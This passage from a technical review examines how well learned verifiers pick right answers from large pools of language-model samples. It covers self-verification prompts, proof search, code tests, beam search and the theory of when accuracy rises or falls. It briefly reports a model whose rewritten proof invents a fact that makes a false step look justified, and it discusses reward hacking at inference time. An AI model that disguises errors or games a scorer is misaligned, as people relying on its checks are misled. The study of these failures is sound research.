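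Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem when, to limit noise, they dropped questions for which 50 random answers would very probably be all right or all wrong. The remaining questions have a reasonable chance of a right answer within 50 samples, so fewer of them can join the set later. A rise between 50 and 200 samples is therefore better evidence for their explanation than a rise with fewer samples. A firmer test would follow each question separately, but they report the trend only for whole benchmarks.

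They also dropped every question that the majority vote over 200 answers got right. Of the questions with any right answer, this leaves at most 7 on AIME, 35 on MATH, 46 on LiveBench Math and 62 on LiveBench Reasoning, before the other filter is applied. On these questions, the most common answer was usually wrong, so the rise was measured on difficult questions. The dropped questions include the easiest ones, the kind on which the outcome verifier of Lightman and colleagues declined slightly.

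With one sample, a question is ambiguous only if that sample is right, and the verifier has to return it, so conditional accuracy starts at 100%. It can therefore rise with N only after it has fallen. This assumes that the set of ambiguous questions is redefined for each pool size. The plot captions call a question ambiguous if the model produced a right answer, without mentioning pool size. If the plots used a fixed set of questions with a right answer somewhere among the 200 samples, the rise would include growing coverage. The main text defines the set by pool size, so the plots probably do too.

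The smaller pools were also random subsets of one run of 200 answers per question. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 20 such subsets, which reduces the random variation from choosing a subset but not from generating the original 200 answers.

### Does rewriting the answers help?

Zhao and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning works well for finding an answer but poorly for checking it. In one of their examples, the problem is to count the rectangles that can be formed from the sides and diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon, and the correct answer is 315. In one candidate solution, the model abandoned several counts, wrote 12²(12 − 1)/4 × ½ × ½ = 594, divided by 3 and answered 198. In the rewritten version, this calculation became a separate lemma. When the model tried to prove the lemma, it found that the expression equals 99, not 594.

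Rewriting can also disguise an error. In a puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a candidate solution inferred without justification that Zara must be lying because Jaxon lies. The puzzle says that Zara trusts her neighbor but does not say who the neighbor is. The rewritten proof stated that Jaxon was the neighbor, which made the false step look justified. The instruction to presume the answer is right may encourage such repairs.

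To measure the effect of rewriting, Zhao and colleagues ran four versions of the prompts on 1,080 solutions to 54 difficult MATH problems and 120 solutions to six AIME problems. They collected 20 verdicts on each solution and counted it as rejected if enough verdicts reported an error. They call a rejected right answer a "false positive" and an accepted wrong answer a "false negative", which reverses the usual meanings, so neither term appears in the table.

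| Prompts | MATH: right answers rejected | MATH: wrong answers accepted | AIME: right answers rejected | AIME: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shortened | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Without rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Parts checked in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

Without rewriting, both kinds of error were more common, by one or two points on MATH and four or five on AIME. The AIME difference comes from a handful of solutions to six problems, so it is weak evidence. Splitting the check into separate conversations did more harm on MATH. These figures also measure how the verifier performs on ordinary solutions, whereas selection from 200 answers depends on the highest-scoring ones. The test therefore does not show whether rewriting contributes to implicit scaling.

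### The cost of 10,000 checks

Checking 200 answers 50 times each takes 10,000 checks per question. On AIME, each check produced about 13,000 tokens, so one question took about 130 million tokens. That cost about $650 at the price Zhao and colleagues used, about $5 per million tokens. They ran each benchmark only once because of the expense.

On the other three benchmarks, they saved money by first giving each answer ten verdicts and discarding the answers that scored below 0.2. If more than 15 of the answers agreed on the final result, they kept only the 15 with the best preliminary scores. This reduced token use by about 70%, which would bring the cost to about $200 per question.

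Comparing verification with majority voting at the same number of answers favors verification, because it ignores the computation spent on checking. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared them at equal computation, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and a trained generative verifier that gave 32 verdicts per solution. The verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions but needed eight times as much computation. To beat the vote's best result by 3.8%, it needed 128 times as much. Voting was therefore the better choice when computation was limited, but verification becomes worthwhile once the vote has stopped improving, as it had for Gemini well before 1,000 answers.

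### Checking with a simple prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well models check answers when simply asked to, without the long prompts. They built a benchmark from cases left over from their search experiments, each consisting of a question with a right and a wrong answer. They gave several models one answer at a time, with a short request to judge it carefully. They left out Gemini 1.5 Pro because it had produced the answers.

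| Model | Right answers recognized | Wrong answers recognized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% |
| Guessing "right" 80% of the time | 80% | 20% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than guessing, mainly because they accepted most of the wrong answers. The two models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, caught more than half of them. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

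Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can verify well, but only with the right prompts. The benchmark alone can't establish this, because it uses different models from the main experiments and its cases are unusually difficult. In their test of the prompts, removing the rewriting step made only a modest difference.

The same benchmark shows that repeated verdicts can help one model and hurt another. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts, o1-preview recognized 79.4% of the wrong answers, up from 68.8%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 17.5%, down from 22.5%. Claude already accepted most of the wrong answers on a single verdict, so the majority usually accepted them too.

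## Do later verifiers and other tasks show the same rise?

Lightman et al. and Zhao et al. both used large proprietary models, mostly on mathematics problems with short answers. Other researchers have tested smaller open models, written proofs, physics questions and computer programs. Most of them used pools of 32 to 256 candidates, so their results don't show what happens beyond 1,000.

### A reward model with 10,000 samples

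Brown and colleagues used much larger pools in 2024 and saw accuracy level off at around 100 samples. Their verifier was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that scored highly on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a leaderboard that ranks models on how well they pick the better of two responses. They generated answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter version, using 128 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH.

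Most of the rare right answers had sound reasoning for a better verifier to detect, so the plateau is probably not due to lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning, which no verifier could recognize. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning in 105 GSM8K solutions that had reached the right answer and found more than 90% of them valid. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were valid, and three of the other four belonged to a single problem with a mistake in its answer key.

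The result does not contradict the rise that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI saw, because the verifiers were so different. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and rates the general quality of a response, while Lightman and colleagues built theirs on GPT-4 and trained it to find the first wrong step.

### Step-level verifiers that reason in words

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, combined step-level and generative verification in one model, ThinkPRM, which writes out a check of every step and marks the step correct or incorrect. One example problem is to find the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block after a 1 × 1 × 1 cube is cut from a corner. ThinkPRM recomputed the surface area of the uncut block as 40. It then considered the claim that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, and accepted the solution's answer of 40. As with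 the verifier of Zhang and colleagues, the score comes from the probability of a final "yes".

To make the training data, the team had another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions from the dataset that Lightman and colleagues had released. They kept 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These checks used about 8,000 of the human labels. For comparison, they trained the same base model on about 712,000 of the labels as a conventional step-level verifier, which scores steps without writing anything. This second verifier is nearly a replication of the 2023 one, with an open 14-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4.

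On 100 MATH-500 problems with solutions by Qwen-2.5-14B, ThinkPRM matched or beat the conventional verifier at every pool size up to 32. It also had the best curve on the 2024 AIME problems. Averaging four checks per solution raised its accuracy on MATH further, but averaging eight was hardly better.

The physics results are more surprising. On 86 PhD-level multiple-choice questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, the conventional verifier's accuracy dropped substantially at 32 solutions, and ThinkPRM finished 8 points ahead. That gap is about seven questions, so its exact size is uncertain. The conventional verifier was trained on the same kind of human step labels as the 2023 one, yet it declined with a pool of only 32. The 2023 verifier had done well on AP Physics with 100 solutions per question, but it had a stronger base model and the questions were at high-school level. Training on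 step labels evidently isn't enough to prevent a decline on unfamiliar material.

Khalifa and colleagues used a weighted vote on every task except AIME, where they chose the top-scored solution because that worked better for every verifier they tried. A single wrong solution with a high score rarely decides a weighted vote, so voting can hide the weakness that best-of-N shows with large pools.

They also warn that scores from generative verifiers tend to cluster near 0 and 1. This may matter little with 32 solutions, but with 2,000, hundreds could score close to 1, and tiny differences between their scores would determine which one ranks first.

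### Searching for proofs

A proof has no short final answer to check against an answer key. Two correct proofs may have almost no sentences in common, so a majority vote is impossible and selection depends entirely on the verifier. Measuring the result is also harder because someone has to read the selected proofs.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which one model writes and checks proofs. It starts with 64 proofs of each problem and checks each proof 64 times. It then pairs each of the 64 proofs with the best average scores separately with eight of its checks, preferring checks that reported an error. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, adding 512 proofs per round. The search runs for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 checks, so the verifier may judge about 8,000 proofs on the hardest problems.

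Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is encouraging because proofs are revised repeatedly to pass the checks, and if the checks tended to miss the same kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw would eventually pass.

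However, Shao and colleagues do not report accuracy against the number of proofs, and their search improves proofs as well as selecting them. Their closest test of selection used 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. For each problem, the model independently wrote and revised 32 proofs, then chose the one it had scored highest. The chosen proofs earned significantly higher marks than the average proof. But the marks came from DeepSeek's own verifier, which had also supplied the rewards for training the generator, so an error that both models fail to detect would not lower the marks.

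Other systems also mix selection with revision. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a rise from 40.7 to 53.4 over five rounds of revision on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems. On the same benchmark, *QED-Nano* (2026) reports a rise from 40.0 to 56.9 for a small model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains that this model repeatedly merges several proofs into new ones before picking one, using about 22 times as many tokens. Much of the gain may therefore come from better proofs rather than from selection. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) cites work on the 2025 IMO in which picking the best of many attempts could remain far behind repeated checking and revision.

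NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested pool size more directly. The team sampled proofs of 30 olympiad-level problems from versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, one trained further by reinforcement learning (RL) and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example proofs. The RL version judged every proof eight times, and the proof with the best average went to a jury of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each problem was worth 7 points, for a maximum of 210.

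| Proofs sampled per problem | Tokens generated (billions) | Jury score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 from RL version | 0.76 | 135 |
| 256 from RL version | 1.59 | 139 |
| 64 from SFT version | 0.80 | 121 |
| 128 from SFT version | 1.60 | 127 |
| 128 from RL, 64 from SFT | 1.55 | 159 |
| 128 from RL, 128 from SFT | 2.36 | 159 |
| 128 each from RL, SFT and the original model | 2.67 | 158 |

Doubling the number of proofs from one version added only four to six points, apparently because further attempts by the same model seldom produced better proofs. The fifth row suggests that the verifier could recognize better proofs when the pool contained them. Adding 64 SFT proofs to the 128 RL proofs raised the score by 24 points with the same verifier, using about as many tokens as 256 RL proofs. Revision helped more than doubling the pool did. A full search by the RL version, with up to eight rounds of 128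 attempts, scored 180, although it also used more verdicts per proof.

The NVIDIA experiments also produced a clear false positive. The system that entered the 2026 IMO required a proof to receive full marks in all 16 verdicts from two versions of the model. On the development problems, 25 proofs met this standard. The jury gave 23 of them 7 points, one 6 points, and one zero. The proof that scored zero relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Eight further verdicts from the original model also all favored it, so more checking by these models would not have caught the mistake.

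The jury also makes grading mistakes, and some are the same as the verifier's. At the IMO, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, but the jury and the system's own verifier had both estimated about 32. Both gave too much credit to the system's proofs of the two problems that were hardest for it, which the official graders gave one point each. Some of the verifier's mistakes may therefore not show up in the table's jury scores.

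Human grading avoids this problem but is slow. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people grade 48 proofs for each of 18 competition problems, which took about 90 hours. At that rate, grading 1,860 proofs for each of the 18 problems would take nearly 3,500 hours. Their trained 8-billion-parameter verifier selected better proofs from these pools than its base model did, but in a separate test it accepted more than 40% of 97 flawed proofs. Judging larger pools also takes more computation, and *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses knockout tournaments to reduce the computation needed to choose among hundreds of proofs.

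### Choosing among programs

Software can be checked differently, by running it against tests. Brown and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repeatedly attempt the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and feature requests from public code repositories. The share of tasks with at least one successful fix rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

These figures measure coverage. The benchmark's own tests identified the successful fixes, and a programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests. A learned verifier could gain at most 40 points by choosing well, but the figures don't show how much of that gain a real one would achieve. Even the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results for 11.3% of the tasks when run repeatedly on the same code.

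Khalifa and colleagues tested learned verifiers on programs, using 200 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming tasks. With Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B as the generator, ThinkPRM beat the conventional step-level verifier by 4.5 points, although its training examples covered only mathematics. A third verifier, trained on many more step labels for mathematics, also struggled. Fixing a bug in a large repository differs from these tasks because the verifier has to judge a change against code spread over many files.

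### Discarding unfinished solutions

A verifier can also score solutions while the generator is still writing them. In *beam search*, the generator produces several possible next steps, the verifier scores each unfinished solution, and only the few highest-scoring ones continue. This repeats from each remaining solution until the solutions are complete.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, with outcome and step-level verifiers of the same size. They measured coverage among the completed solutions, not selection accuracy.

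With one completed solution per problem, search did better, leading by more than 20 points on GSM8K with the step-level verifier. By 16 solutions the lead was gone, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. The reversal was larger on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, DeepSeekMath's search with a step-level verifier went from 2.5 points ahead with one solution to 37.8 points behind with 32. Search fell behind even though it generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it kept.

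Best-of-N uses the verifier only after every solution is complete, so the verifier's mistakes cannot reduce coverage. Beam search uses the verifier on unfinished solutions. If it gives low scores to all those that could still succeed, the search drops them permanently and coverage falls. For example, if a solution takes ten steps and the search has a 97% chance of keeping at least one sound candidate at each step, the chance that a sound candidate survives all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

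Yu, Li and Wang found that searches failed mainly because they discarded unfinished solutions that could still have succeeded. To identify these solutions, the researchers had the generator complete each unfinished solution several times and checked whether any completion reached a right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with an outcome verifier, the search had produced at least one such candidate and then discarded every one it had.

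Unfinished solutions are also harder to judge, because a sound opening may look unpromising until its purpose becomes clear. In one experiment, the researchers completed each unfinished solution once and scored the full version with the same outcome verifier. Replacing the original score with this one improved the selections by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Choosing partly at random helped too, by up to 11.8 points, because it gave low-scored candidates some chance of being kept.

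These results are a warning about search, but they are not a failed replication of the 2023 experiment. They measure whether a right answer remains when the search ends, whereas best-of-N tests whether the verifier can find a right answer among all the completed ones.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a theory of how wide a search should be. They imagine one right candidate among n, with all the others wrong. The right one is better by an amount Δ, and the verifier's scores contain random errors with standard deviation σ. Among many wrong candidates, the luckiest gets a large boost from these errors, roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). On average, it catches up with the right candidate when the pool reaches

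n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ, 91 when Δ is three times σ, and nearly 3,000 when Δ is four times σ. A modest improvement in the verifier can therefore allow a much larger pool.

The formula does not give the point at which best-of-N starts to decline, because it assumes a single right candidate however large the pool. Repeated sampling normally adds right answers along with wrong ones, and the right ones can also receive lucky scores. Search is still useful at the limit, since in this model the top-scored candidate is always more likely to be right than one picked at random from the same pool.

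Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, keeping four of 16 candidates at each step in the widest setting. When they scored candidates by the probability the generator assigned to its own text, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 54.3% for a Llama model and from 42.4% to 38.5% for Mistral, and stayed flat for Qwen. On one biology question, the search dropped the path to the right answer in favor of a wrong one that scored only 0.009 higher.

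All three models improved with a trained step-level verifier, Mistral by 8.9 points. The declines therefore came from a score not trained to detect errors. The gains also fit the results of Yu, Li and Wang, where narrow search helped and search fell behind only as it widened.

### Results by pool size

The table covers experiments in which a learned verifier chose among complete solutions. Only Lightman and colleagues' result shows accuracy still rising beyond 1,000 samples. The other experiments that found a rise used too few samples to reveal a decline like the one that began after 400 samples in the 2021 experiment.

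| Largest pool | Study | Generator | Verifier | Task | Accuracy as the pool grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 1,000** | | | | | |
| 10,000 | Brown and colleagues | Llama-3, 8B and 70B | Reward model | GSM8K, MATH | Levelled off near 100 |
| 3,200 | Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3, 6B | Outcome | GSM8K | Rose to 400, then fell |
| 1,860 | Lightman and colleagues | GPT-4 | Step-level | MATH | Rose |
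| **Tens or hundreds** | | | | | |
| 512 | Yu, Wu and Block | Llama-3.2, 3B | Reward model | GSM8K | Rose, then fell |
| 256 | Moshkov and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Ultra, RL version | The same model | Olympiad proofs | Rose slightly from 128 |
| 200 | Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Mathematics, reasoning | Rose |
| 32 | Shao and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-V2 | The same model | Olympiad proofs | Above the single-proof average, by DeepSeek's own marks |
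| 32 | Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 14B | ThinkPRM | MATH | Rose, with a weighted vote |
| 32 | Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 32B | Conventional step-level | Physics | Fell at 32, with a weighted vote |

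## What must be true of a verifier's scores for accuracy to keep rising?

Whether accuracy rises, levels off or falls on a given problem depends on how the chance that an answer is right changes with its score.

### When a higher score means a better chance

On a given problem, if a higher-scoring answer is always at least as likely to be right as a lower-scoring one, the chance that best-of-N returns a right answer never falls as N grows. When a new sample scores below the current top answer, best-of-N keeps the answer it had. When the new sample scores higher, best-of-N switches to it, and it is at least as likely to be right as the answer it replaces.

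A verifier can meet this condition and still make many errors. Its highest-scored answers may be right only 60% of the time, as long as its lower-scored answers are right no more often. Only the order of the scores matters, because best-of-N picks the highest-scored answer. If the condition holds on every problem in a test set, accuracy over the whole set cannot fall as N grows.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a curve Q(u), the chance that an answer is right if it outscores a fraction u of the generator's answers to the same problem. The accuracy of best-of-N is

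∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank, which shifts towards the top as N grows. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy, as a function of N, has no more turning points than Q. Accuracy can therefore decline only if, over some range of scores, a higher score means a lower chance of being right. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, accuracy does the same.

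The position of that region determines when the decline appears. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has no effect unless the pool contains an answer scored that high, which has a probability of 1% with 10 samples, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. On Tim's problem in the first section, the persuasive wrong solutions made up the top 0.5%, so accuracy started to fall while the pools were still small. With the 2021 verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy fell after 400 samples, which suggests that the verifier's flaws were mostly in the top fraction of a percent. Yu and colleagues moved some of the wrong answers out of this top region by subtracting a penalty for atypical responses.

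Gui and colleagues also looked for such regions in real scores. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each MATH-500 and GSM8K problem and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, no accuracy curve showed a statistically clear decline. When they were given only the answer, the accuracy of one of them, Tulu, peaked on MATH-500 at four samples and fell 6.0 points by 256. The 1% of answers that Tulu scored highest were right 5.4 points more often than the average answer when it had the question but 3.1 points less often when it didn't, which matches the change in the curve.

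The missing information was probably not the cause. When the researchers kept the question's place in the input but masked its text, the drop shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. Gui and colleagues tested another 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. But pools of 32 would miss most flaws in the top 0.1%.

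A year earlier, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had described four possible curves: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Their theorem states that accuracy changes direction at most once, whatever errors the verifier makes. This is too strong. Suppose that the answers in the bottom 50% of scores are all wrong, the next 49% are all right, and the top 1% are wrong except for the top 0.01%, which are right. Best-of-N is then right 49% of the time with one sample, 90% with 10, 10% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 100,000. Gui and colleagues' result allows for this, because Q itself changes direction more than once in this example.

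### Verifiers that only accept or reject

Some verifiers, such as unit tests, only accept or reject. Let p be the share of samples that are right, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Each sample is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

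tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

If no answer passes, the system returns nothing and fails. Its accuracy with N samples is therefore the probability above times the chance that at least one answer passes. That chance is 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that a single answer passes. Iyengar derives the same accuracy formula for a random choice among the answers that pass.

Suppose 10% of samples are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 13.5% of samples pass, and two thirds of those are right.

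| Samples (N) | Something passes | Selection accuracy | Coverage | Conditional selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 65% | 78% |
| 20 | 94% | 63% | 88% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% |

As more answers are sampled, selection accuracy rises and then flattens but never falls, while conditional selection accuracy keeps falling because extra samples give wrong answers more chances to be accepted first.

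The ceiling depends on the ratio t/f and on how hard the problem is. If the verifier accepted 2.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the ceiling would be 80%. The ceiling would be only 15% with the original verifier on a problem that the generator solves 1% of the time.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how a known error rate affects accuracy. A model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and an exact grader picked a right answer on 77% of the questions, the same as coverage. Flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts at random cut this to 53%, not far above the 46% from majority voting. With 30% flipped, accuracy was 29%, compared with 21% for a single answer. An error rate of 10% lowers accuracy this much because wrong answers outnumber right ones on hard questions. By the formula, that error rate limits accuracy to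 90% on a question the model solves half the time, 50% on one it solves one time in ten, and 8% on one it solves one time in a hundred.

Stroebl and colleagues found the ceiling using the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, as the verifier. They used larger hidden sets of tests to decide which programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when weaker models had written them. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

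Iyengar reports that, on HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The share of accepted programs that are right can still be larger for GPT-4o than for Vicuna-7B, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs.

Accuracy doesn't fall in this setting, but usefulness can if false positives carry a penalty. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty at four times the value of a correct program and counted tasks with no passing program as zero, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero.

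Their measurements for Llama 3.1 8B show how this happens. On HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy for the model (87% success rate) and 42% were hard (13%). The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of the incorrect ones. An accepted program is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted program on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks.

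If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, these numbers give an expected value of 0.45 per task with one attempt and 0.47 with two. After that, the value declines towards 0.43. Over the same range, the share of tasks that get a correct program rises from 56% to 72%, so whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does.

Taking the majority of several verdicts on each answer can also lower the ceiling. Iyengar shows that this happens exactly when voting multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones. He tested this with eight language models as judges, drawing one at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and that of right ones from 93% to 96%, which lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. On the GPQA science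 questions, the same change reduced the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter, raised the ceiling on 86% of the problems, and improved accuracy with 64 samples by 4.8 points.

If the highest-scoring answer is selected instead of any accepted answer, the share of right answers at the very top of the scores limits accuracy. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. Iyengar compared the judges with a score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, above the judges' 81%. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

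### What the ROC curve determines

A verifier that gives graded scores becomes a different pass/fail test at each threshold. The *ROC curve* plots the share of right answers that pass, T, against the share of wrong answers that pass, F, as the threshold varies. It starts at the origin, where the threshold is so high that nothing passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everything passes. The slope at each point is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to score exactly at that threshold.

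If a higher score always means an answer is more likely to be correct, the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as it moves away from the origin. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the curve is concave, the accuracy of best-of-N on a single question never declines as N grows.

They also derive the exact accuracy from the curve. A wrong answer wins if all the other N − 1 samples score lower. If a fraction F of wrong answers and T(F) of right ones score higher than it does, a random sample scores lower with probability

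ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Adding up the chances that each of the N samples is a wrong winner gives

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

When N is large, ψ^(N−1) is close to zero except where F is small, so only the start of the ROC curve matters. If g is the slope there, accuracy approaches

gp / (gp + 1 − p).

This is the ceiling for an accept-or-reject verifier with g in place of t/f. For a problem with 10% right answers, a slope of 18 again gives 67%, and a slope of 100 gives 92%. A slope of 1 gives 10%, which is no better than choosing at random. If a positive share of right answers outscores every wrong answer, the limit is 100%.

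When only a few answers are sampled, accuracy depends on the whole ROC curve. Let A be the area under the curve, which is also the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Going from one sample to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where p is the chance that a single sample is right. The second sample therefore changes accuracy by the same amount for any two verifiers with the same A, even if one's curve is steep at the origin and the other's is flat.

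Dorner and colleagues conclude that a verifier's accuracy with few samples generally does not predict its accuracy with many. Suppose we measure a verifier's accuracy up to some pool size, and its accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as the pool grows. Two other verifiers could match those measurements as closely as we like, even though one's accuracy eventually falls to 0% and the other's rises to 100%. If we know the ROC curve is concave, we can rule out a fall, but the measurements still don't show how high accuracy will go.

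In experiments, ROC curves estimated from 1,000 answers to each of a few questions gave predicted accuracies that closely matched the observed ones. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy with up to three samples, but their accuracy differed with more. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a verifier with 4 billion parameters likewise matched one with 32 billion when there were few samples, but not when there were more.

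Dorner and colleagues also studied a system that keeps sampling until one answer scores above a fixed threshold. As the threshold rises, the system's accuracy approaches the same limit that the verifier sets for best-of-N. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, the system is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples.

### The best right answer against the best wrong one

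Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Both top scores tend to increase as the pool grows, and accuracy depends on which increases faster. Whether a second sample helps depends only on whether a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one. Accuracy in very large pools depends only on the upper tails of the two score distributions. Each of these conditions can favor right or wrong answers, which gives four cases.

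If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which case applies depends on how the two groups compare in mean and in standard deviation, a measure of spread.

| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
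| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean supplies the top-scoring answer in the long run. The third row matters most here. Such a verifier prefers right answers on average and would do well on a test with pairs of answers. But its scores for wrong answers vary more, so a few of them are extremely high.

Yano and colleagues estimate when the wrong answers catch up. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two top scores equal gives

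n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) ).

With a difference in means of 1, the crossover n* is about 7 if the spreads differ by 0.5, about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25 and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. A small change in the spreads can therefore move the crossover from a small pool to one too large to sample in practice. Dalal and colleagues derived a limit on search width that has nearly the same form, but it uses the spread of the errors instead of the difference in spreads, because the score of their single right candidate does not rise as the pool grows.

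The crossover is a leading-order estimate of the peak. It ignores, for example, that right and wrong answers are not equally common. It agreed well with the peak in simulations by Yano and colleagues, but it can come much later than the peak. In the next table, 30% of samples are assumed to be right. Their scores have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, while the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0. The third column shows the score above which a higher score makes an answer less likely to be right.

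| Spread of wrong answers | Crossover n* | Turning point | Samples above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 1.8 | 1 in 7 |
| 1.25 | 3,000 | 2.8 | 1 in 49 |
| 1.2 | 270,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 176 |

In the first row, accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to a peak of about 44% with six, then falls to 26% with 100 and below 10% with 1,000. In the second row, it peaks at about 55% near 40 samples, long before the crossover, and falls to about 43% by 3,000. The last column indicates the peak better than n* does here, because accuracy starts to fall when the selected answer usually comes from above the turning point.

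Gui and colleagues analyze a verifier whose score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error that is equally large for good and bad answers. If the errors are normally distributed, accuracy never declines, as in the equal-spread case above. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, accuracy levels off. When true quality is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the ceiling has the same form as before, with e^(1/b) as the slope, where b is the scale of the errors. If b is 0.5 and 10% of answers are right, the ceiling is 45%.

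With even heavier tails, accuracy eventually falls back to that of a random choice. An extreme score then mostly reflects an extreme error, and such errors are as common among wrong answers as among right ones. In simulations with Student's t distributions, accuracy clearly declined within 512 samples for the four distributions with the heaviest tails. It showed no decline for the one with the lightest tails, although the theory predicts a decline with more samples.

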